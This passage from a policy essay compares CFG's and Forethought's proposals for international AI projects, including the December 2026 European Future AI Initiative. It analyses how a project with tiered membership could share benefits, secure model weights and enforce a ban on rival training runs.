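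| Non-members | Universities and firms may join some programmes | Countries "in good standing" get limited model access and the last 10% of the shares |
| Ban on rival training | None | No training run above 10²⁷ computing operations without the project's approval |

The most important difference is in the last row. CFG wants Europe to have its own strong laboratory alongside the American companies, while Forethought wants a single project to monopolize AGI development, at least for a time, so that it can slow down when the work becomes dangerous.

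### What governments have done

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, an open, non-profit research laboratory. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will start with more than €1 billion, and private founders such as the chipmaker AMD have pledged €800 million of seed money over five years. The governments also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year. That equals about 11,400 AI chips running continuously, roughly a ninth of the number planned for one EU gigafactory.

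The laboratory appears to have grown out of a Franco-German plan that CFG had endorsed, but its starting budget is only about a thirtieth of what CFG asked for in its blueprint. It will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium. The EU created this legal form to speed up projects among several countries, according to the OECD's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)* (2025). Other EU members may join one later.

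Before the launch, Hoos and Irgens, who head a confederation of European AI laboratories, had complained that the Commission's AI schemes were nothing like CERN. They wanted a group of willing states to found a body with its own treaty, a central site and long-term funding from governments alone. The new laboratory has such a group, but most of its announced seed money is private, and it will be based on EU law, not its own treaty.

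European cooperation on AI is already à la carte, with different countries joining different projects. Krempl (2026) reported in *Europe's billion-euro offensive* that nineteen EU countries are taking part in an industrial AI project worth more than €10 billion. Six countries are paying for a new supercomputer in Finland together with EuroHPC, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*. There is no public sign of a comparable step towards Forethought's plan, which could not start without the United States.

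### The argument for unequal terms

The case for letting states join an AI project on different terms has five premises:

1. States differ in how much they are willing and able to commit.
2. An agreement on unequal terms is better than none, or than a uniform one that asks very little.
3. The project can withhold benefits from states that commit less.
4. States with lighter obligations cannot undo the work of the others.
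5. A state can take on more later, on terms it could realistically meet.

The first premise is hardly in doubt, since only seven of the EU's 27 members launched the new laboratory. The second depends on what each state would otherwise do. A country with no leading AI company might have no say over AGI at all, so even a small vote would be an improvement. The United States could go ahead alone, so the others have to offer it something. They can, because American developers depend on chip-making machines from the Netherlands and chips from Taiwan. The third and fourth premises hold for only some of the project's benefits and obligations.

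### Which benefits leak

Under the joining condition introduced earlier, a state compares what it would gain as a member with the share of the benefit, s, that it would get anyway. With six insiders and a benefit of 2 from each participant, it joins if its cost is below 14 − 12s. The values of s below are guesses, but the order is probably right:

| Benefit | Share that leaks | Joins if cost is below |
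|---|---|---|
| Computing time | 0 | 14 |
| Revenue | 0.1 | 12.8 |
| Advanced models that only members may use | 0.1 | 12.8 |
| Models that anyone may download | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Published safety research | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Security from a ban on rival projects | 1 | 2 |

Access to a joint project's models can be restricted or open to everyone. CFG suggests publishing early models, licensing riskier ones to approved companies and running the most dangerous ones only on the laboratory's own computers. Under this plan, membership would become more attractive as the models improved. The new European laboratory has committed to open science, so countries will need other reasons to join, such as influence or the chance to train their researchers.

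The formula overstates how strongly revenue and computing time attract members, because members have to divide them. A new member brings money or chips but also takes a share of the returns. These benefits can make membership a fair bargain, but unlike open borders in Schengen, they don't make it more attractive with each new member.

Non-members can get almost all the benefit of safety research once the project publishes it, but this does little harm. If a company outside the project uses the research to make its own systems safer, the members gain too. The members only need to avoid relying on the research to attract new members or funding.

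The ban on rival projects causes the most trouble because, by itself, it attracts the countries whose restraint matters least. Every country is safer if nobody trains dangerous models in secret, whether or not it has signed, but a country that signs gives up the chance to train such models itself. A country with no large AI developer loses almost nothing by signing, so it will sign readily, while the United States or China would lose a great deal.

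Some countries may also see the project as a threat, which makes s negative. They would give up more to get in, but if the founders refuse them or ask too much, they have a reason to build a rival. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that would be open to any state, whatever its values. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared it with 14 other bodies and agreements on AI and found that none of the established multilateral bodies combined open entry with a focus on development. In June 2026 the organization still had no charter, budget or voting rules, so it was more a sign of demand than a competitor. Forethought would invite China to join later and leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely.

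### Obligations that one exception defeats

The fourth premise holds for obligations to contribute money or computing time and to take part in applications. If one state pays €2 billion and another €100 million, the project has €2.1 billion, and the small payment does not reduce the value of the large one. Computing time adds up in the same way. States can differ even more in which applications they join, because a country that stays out of a medical programme does not make the medicine less effective for the others.

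Uneven commitment fails for the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose seven states each hold a copy and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of losing it to theft in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 13 per cent (1 − 0.98⁷). If one state is careless and its risk is 20 per cent, the total rises to 29 per cent, even if the other six keep their risk at 2 per cent.

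The project can avoid this problem by varying access instead of security standards. Under CFG's proposal, partial members would never hold the sensitive models, so their weaker protection would not matter. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and splitting them among the nine founders, so that at least six would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. Anyone who stole one founder's share would get nothing useful. But the project also has to run its models, and every data centre that does so needs the same strict protection.

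A training ban is harder to vary between countries. Companies could rent or build data centres in any exempt country, even one with few chips, just as some firms move to countries with low taxes. The ban therefore has to cover every place where a large training run is possible, including countries with no AI developers of their own.

Intelsat had a similar rule that did not last. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the first agreements in 1964 ruled out separate regional satellite systems. The United States wanted to keep that rule, but the permanent agreements of 1973 included a procedure for approving such systems, which were competing with Intelsat by the 1980s. A training ban that weakened in the same way would fail at its main task.

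CFG's laboratory would not have this difficulty, because it would not forbid others from training models. Uneven membership is therefore much better suited to a project that only builds AI than to one that must also stop others from building it.

### An example with three layers

Suppose twelve states want both a joint laboratory and a training ban. They could put the obligations that allow no exceptions into a common base and let members differ in the rest:

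| Layer | Members | Obligations | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | All 12 | No frontier training outside the project, inspection of large data centres, a small fee | All 12 |
| Inner group | 4 | Guarding the weights to one standard, most of the money | The 4, but releasing a model also needs a majority of the other 8 |
| Optional programmes | Any that wish | Money and computing for medicine, weather forecasts or translation | The participants in each |

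If a state leaves the weather programme, the only effect is that the programme shrinks, as an ESA programme would. But a state that breaks the training ban loses its benefits in all three layers. The euro countries made a similar link when they reserved rescue loans for countries that had ratified the Fiscal Compact.

Whether this penalty works depends on what the project can withhold, so a project that lets anyone download its models gives up its best means of enforcing a ban. Suppose access to the models is worth 6 to one of the outer states, computing time 2 and contracts for its firms 1. The state would lose all 9 if it broke the ban by building its own model, so it would comply if that model were worth 7. If anyone could download the project's models, the state would lose only 3 and would build its own.

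A state with a large AI industry might value its own model at 20, and a penalty of this size would not deter it. Such a state has to be in the inner group from the start, with enough control to prefer the joint project to its own. Forethought gives a similar reason for offering the United States 52 per cent.

Two rules would keep the inner group and the outer states from blocking each other. An outer state that passes published security tests should be able to join the inner group by majority vote, so that no single member can keep it waiting, as Austria did with Romania's entry to Schengen. The inner group should also pay for its own data centres. If it relied on the common budget, an outer state could block the money over an unrelated quarrel, as Hungary did with the guarantee for the Ukraine loan.

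### No common court or market

EU members that opt out of one policy still share a court, a budget and a single market with the other members. A government that broke its promises in one area would therefore endanger its cooperation in many others. Japan, Canada and Germany share no such framework, so fewer ties would keep them in a joint project.

ESA and Intelsat show that states can run expensive technology together without a common market, as long as each gets something it values. CFG's laboratory could also be an EU body, a "joint undertaking" like EuroHPC, so most of its members would already be subject to the EU's Court of Justice.

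Forethought relies on physical controls instead. Besides the split weights, leaders of all the founding countries would have switches that could shut down the project's data centres. These are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once AGI exists. But half the computing power would be on American soil, where the government could try to disable the switches. The other members could not outvote the United States either, because enforcing the draft treaty takes two thirds of the votes and they have 48 per cent between them. The treaty could therefore be enforced against a smaller shareholder such as New Zealand, but only the United States' own votes would allow it to be enforced against the United States.

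### A lead that latecomers cannot close

The fifth premise is that a state can take on more later. In Jensen and Slapin's model, outsiders fall behind because the insiders move policy away from what the outsiders want. In AI, outsiders could also fall behind in ability, because the insiders could use each AI model to help build the next. If a country joined after ten years, the founders might no longer need anything from it.

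Intelsat's founders dealt with this by making the first agreement temporary. The United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes, and the permanent agreements capped its share at 40 per cent. That worked partly because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to agree to such terms if its dominance in AI is growing.

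The 2026 design copies the temporary agreement but sets the deadline for permanent terms at five years after the arrival of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. By then, a country that controlled the most capable AI would have little reason to give up votes. Latecomers would be safer if the first treaty reserved shares for them and required new negotiations before AGI, while the founders still needed the latecomers' money, chips or researchers. The strongest founder might still refuse to honor these terms.

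### Whether there is time

Schengen's founders took almost ten years to open their borders after their first agreement, and the euro launched about seven years after the Maastricht Treaty. AI may change radically in much less time.

Setting up an organization can be quicker than that. Governments negotiated Intelsat's first agreements in two years, and EuroHPC was working ten months after the Commission proposed it, according to CFG. Both the Intelsat agreements and the new European laboratory began with a small group, which supports starting with the countries that are willing. But the laboratory also shows that a small group can be slow. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promoted a CERN for AI in February 2025, and CFG expected the Franco-German version to launch in early 2026. It did not launch until December, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier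 research lab* puts the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. That would be more than two years after von der Leyen promoted the idea, even though the project had no training ban to negotiate.

Funding is another cause of delay. When the EU invited bids for its €30 billion gigafactories in July 2026, only about €1 billion had been committed, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026).

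Attracting outside countries was the slowest part of Schengen's growth. An AI laboratory can add members gradually, but the few countries able to train the most dangerous models would have to accept a training ban from the start, even if everything else about their membership differed.

That group of countries would also grow. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about a tenth of that in two years. Forethought's proposal would let the project lower its threshold as methods improve, but more countries would be able to exceed a lower threshold. An exemption that was harmless when granted could defeat the ban a few years later.
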